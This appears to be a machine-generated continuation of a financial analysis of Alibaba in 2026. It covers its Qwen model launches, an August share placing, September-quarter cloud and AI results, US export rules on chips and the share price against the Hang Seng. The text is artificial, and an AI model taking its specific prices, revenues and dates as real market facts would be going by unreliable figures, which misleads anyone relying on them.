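A higher share price lets a company raise the same amount by selling fewer shares. The launch and the other company news of 3 August had added an estimated 3.5% to 4.5% to Alibaba's value. If the share price still included that gain three weeks later, Alibaba would have needed to sell 26 million to 33 million more shares without it. The new holders' stake would have been only slightly larger, at about 3.7% instead of 3.57%.

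The July rally made a bigger difference. At the end of June, the ADS traded at about $96, or HK$94 per ordinary share. At that price, with the same 3.6% discount, Alibaba would have had to sell about 880 million shares, giving the new holders 4.4% of the company. Much of the rally came before anyone had seen Qwen3.8-Max.

Nothing in the filings suggests that Alibaba timed the launch to support the placing. Both dates have simpler explanations. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July, and Alibaba was releasing a new Max model about every three months. As for the placing, companies often sell shares soon after publishing results, when buyers have up-to-date accounts and the company is less likely to be holding back important news. Shareholders had also authorised the board in September 2025 to issue up to 10% more shares, so the board could sell them over a weekend without a vote.

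Alibaba probably benefited from having a strong new model to show investors when it asked them for money for AI. The size of that benefit is impossible to measure, but Alibaba still had to sell at the July preview's starting price.

The sale looks much better for the company in hindsight. At HK$82.45, the price on the morning of 20 November, Alibaba would have needed to sell about 970 million shares to raise the same amount, even without a discount. Investors who bought in August had lost 27% by then.

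### Qwen4-Max and the October sell-off

Alibaba soon followed Qwen3.8-Max with a cheaper model, Qwen4-Max. 饶 dates its release to September, while Stan dates its launch to 16 November. Most likely, Alibaba presented the model in September, when it held its annual cloud conference, and opened it fully to customers in November.

At the September conference, T-Head also presented its next AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, which it plans to release commercially in the first quarter of 2027. That chip may matter more to shareholders than Qwen4-Max, because by November Alibaba's growth depended on how many chips it could get.

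It would be very hard to measure how Qwen4-Max affected the shares. If investors first learned about it in September, the share price already reflected most of its value before November. The US Commerce Department also published new export rules on 16 November that threatened Alibaba's supply of computing power.

Between those dates, Hong Kong's technology shares fell sharply. The Hang Seng Tech Index dropped below 4,000 on 21 October and below 3,800 the next day, according to headlines from 第一财经. It was back to where it had been in September 2024, when the Chinese government announced a large package of measures to support the economy and stock market. The newspaper's market commentary said a recovery would need stronger government policy, which suggests the trouble went well beyond Alibaba or AI.

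### The September-quarter results

Alibaba's results of 19 November were the first to include sales of Qwen3.8-Max, which was available for about two months of the quarter. The table gives the main figures in billions of yuan.

| | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| Growth from a year earlier | 45% | 53% |
| AI product revenue | 12.4 | 17.9 |
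| Cloud profit | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| AI Labs and Applications profit | −13.9 | −10.5 |
| Group profit | 27.3 | 32.6 |
| Capital expenditure | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow | −44.7 | −34.5 |

Cloud revenue beat analysts' forecast of 59.8 billion yuan, as 证券时报's *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (2026) reports. Revenue from outside customers grew 64%, and AI product revenue rose 45% in a single quarter.

Qwen3.8-Max may have contributed to this, but Alibaba doesn't publish revenue by model. It credited demand from AI labs that train and run their own models, and from industries such as cars, finance and biotechnology. Many of those customers rent computing power and may never use Qwen. In August, Wu said Alibaba was running both Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max on its own T-Head chips for outside customers. Management said Alibaba's own models and other companies' models earned similar gross margins.

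The most encouraging figure for the AI strategy is the combined loss of two segments, which fell from 8.2 billion yuan in the June quarter to 1.7 billion in the September quarter. Neither segment's result means much alone, because the cloud division doesn't carry the full cost of the models it sells. If both keep improving at a similar rate, they could soon break even.

AI Labs and Applications still lost 2.4 yuan for every yuan of revenue, down from 4.2 yuan in the June quarter. Alibaba blamed investment in AI and the cost of running the Qwen app. Most internet services spend almost nothing to serve an extra user, but Alibaba pays for the computing power used to answer each question, so a popular free app can lose more money as it grows.

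Group profit rose 260% from a year earlier, mostly because of quick commerce. Alibaba had spent heavily on delivery subsidies in the September quarter of 2025, so profit in that quarter was low. Its older shopping business hardly grew. Revenue from merchants' advertising and commissions fell 5%, but would have risen 1% without an accounting change.

Net income rose 213% to 64.4 billion yuan, but that is an even poorer guide to the business than the 75% fall in the previous quarter. Alibaba recorded 73.3 billion yuan of interest and investment gains, more than its net income, according to the news site 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026). Adjusted net income, which excludes such items, was 19.9 billion yuan, 92% higher than a year earlier but about 25% below the forecast of 26.6 billion.

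Free cash flow was less negative than in the June quarter, mainly because Alibaba bought less equipment, but also because customers paid for some cloud services in advance. Alibaba spent less than Tencent, whose capital expenditure reached 81.4 billion yuan. In the June quarter, Alibaba had outspent Tencent by 28%.

### Wu's new guidance

On the November call, Wu lowered expectations for 2027. In August, management had told investors that cloud growth would speed up over the coming quarters, and it did in the September quarter. Wu now expected cloud growth of 30% to 45% in the next year and a return to 50% or more by 2028.

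The reason was the export rule of 16 November. Ganglani (2026) explains in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that companies now need an American licence to sell advanced chips to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Large data centres also need one to provide substantial computing power to Chinese customers. 凤凰网 reports that data centres already doing so have 90 days to get the licence, which gives them until mid-February 2027.

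The rule makes it harder for Alibaba to rent advanced chips abroad for training its models, and it may limit what the company's own foreign data centres can buy. Alibaba serves Qwen's dollar-paying customers from Singapore, one of the five countries. Wu said the company was still assessing the effect on its overseas cloud business, according to 东方财富网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：正在评估算力出口规则对海外云业务的影响* (2026).

The table compares his November guidance with the targets he and his managers set in March and May.

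| | March and May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue from outside cloud and AI customers | Over $100 billion within five years | $100 billion by 2030 |
| Long-term profit margin | 20% | 20% |
| Growth | Over 40% a year on average | 30% to 45% next year, 50% or more by 2028 |
| Computing capacity | About ten times the 2022 level | Long-term target of 20 gigawatts may fall |
| Investment | Far above 380 billion yuan | Overall plan may fall |

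The industry measures the size of data centres by the electricity they draw, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Wu kept the 2030 goal, but reaching it will now take faster growth in the later years. Judging by the first three quarters, revenue from outside customers will probably be about 160 billion yuan in 2026. Morningstar puts the goal at 690 billion yuan. If revenue grows 45% in 2027, it must then grow 44% a year through 2030 to reach the goal. If it grows only 30% in 2027, it must then grow 49% a year. Wu's forecast of at least 50% growth by 2028 would be enough in either case, but only if Alibaba sustained that rate through 2030, when the business would be several times larger.

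T-Head is supposed to make this possible. Wu said its current chips could already train very large models, and that Alibaba's progress with Chinese computing power was "already ahead of our original expectations". But he doesn't expect production to increase substantially until 2027 and 2028, so Alibaba's main problem is getting enough chips.

James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, expected the rule to have no effect on the company's cloud business, which mainly runs finished models and can do so on Chinese chips. But Martin Lau, Tencent's president, admitted that training the next Hunyuan model would take longer and said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba has more to lose in cloud computing because it plans much faster growth there. Tencent's division that includes cloud computing grew only 9.4% in the September quarter.

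The Japanese bank Mizuho saw the slowdown as a delay that didn't change the case for buying Alibaba. It raised its target price from $200 to $205 per ADS, almost two and a half times the market price. Mizuho also argued that scarce computing power could support the cloud division's prices and margins. That is plausible, since Alibaba was already charging more in May because of shortages, but higher prices on limited capacity won't produce $100 billion of revenue.

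### The cost and management's reply

Investors' main worry is how long Alibaba will keep spending more than it takes in. Wu said in November that he expected the heaviest spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and positive cash flow in the second half of 2028.

If free cash flow stayed at its average for the last two quarters, about minus 40 billion yuan a quarter, Alibaba would use up another 277 billion yuan by mid-2028. Its net cash after the placing was probably about 240 billion yuan. Alibaba could cover the difference from its 488 billion yuan of cash and liquid investments, but its debt would then exceed what remained of them. The outflow could be larger if spending peaks in 2027, as Wu expects.

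Alibaba might therefore raise more money. In the placing agreement, it promised not to issue new shares, except to staff, for 90 days after the sale closed. That period ended on 24 November. Alibaba could also raise money through T-Head, which has filed confidentially for a stock market listing. A listing could pay for chip development without directly diluting Alibaba's shareholders, though they would own less of T-Head.

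Management still replies that the spending has to come first and pays for itself within three years. Xu added in August that the servers last five years, which leaves at least two years of positive cash flow. Management expected the payback time to fall to about two and a half years as margins improved.

These claims imply very good returns. If servers cost 100 yuan and bring in 33 yuan a year after running costs, they pay for themselves in three years and bring in about 167 yuan over five, a return of 20% a year. If they pay for themselves in two and a half years, the return is about 29%.

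The weak point is the assumption that a server lasts five years, which may be optimistic because AI chips improve quickly. If newer chips make a server uneconomic after four years, a three-year payback gives a return of less than 13%. If that happens after three years, the return is zero. But export controls could keep old chips valuable for longer in China, because customers there can't easily get better ones.

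The payback figure also leaves out the cost of developing the models that customers run on those servers, so the combined result of the cloud and AI segments is a better guide. That result was improving fast by September, which is the strongest evidence for management's case. The case for patience is weaker when it comes from banks with an interest in the outcome. On 20 August Alibaba cited Morgan Stanley's view that higher capital expenditure should bring better returns in the medium term, and three days later Morgan Stanley was one of the four banks leading the placing.

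### The shares against the market

Alibaba published its September-quarter results on 19 November, after the Hong Kong market closed. In New York that day, the ADS rose as high as $88.20 but ended down 1.3% at $83.31, near its lowest price of the year. At 10:17 the next morning in Hong Kong, the shares were up 2.4% at HK$82.45, while the Hang Seng was down 1.8% and the Hang Seng Tech Index 3.9%. More than half of Alibaba's rise only brought the shares level with their New York close, but they still beat the technology index by more than 6 points, about as much as on launch day.

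| Date | Event | Hong Kong price | Change from 3 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Last close before the launch | HK$117.0 | −6.5% |
| 3 August | Launch of Qwen3.8-Max | HK$125.2 | |
| 21 August | Last close before the placing | HK$123.0 | −1.8% |
| 24 August | First close after the placing | About HK$112.5 | −10.1% |
| 19 November | Last close before the September-quarter results | About HK$80.5 | −35.7% |
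| 20 November, 10:17 a.m. | Morning after the results | HK$82.45 | −34.1% |

The Hang Seng fell too, from about 26,000 at the close on 3 August to 22,272.52 on 4 December, according to 新华社's *港股4日跌1.17% 收报22272.52点* (2026). That is a 14% drop, compared with 34% for Alibaba, so Alibaba's market-adjusted return since the launch was roughly −20 percentage points.

This comparison is approximate because Alibaba's price is from two weeks before the index level, but the difference in dates can't change the conclusion that Alibaba did much worse than the market. Alibaba would have matched the Hang Seng only if the index had been near 17,100 on 20 November and then risen 30% in two weeks. Alibaba's shares also fell more than the index on 4 December, by 2.84% against 1.17%, according to 金融界's market report for that day.

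The placing explains only a small part of this. The shares fell another 28% after the close on 24 August, by which time investors knew the details of the placing. The October sell-off, the export rule, weak shopping revenue and the cost of AI could all have contributed, but the available prices are too far apart in time to separate their effects. Faster cloud growth alone was clearly not enough to support the shares, which reached their lowest level of the year even as that growth rose from 45% in the June quarter to 53% in the September quarter.
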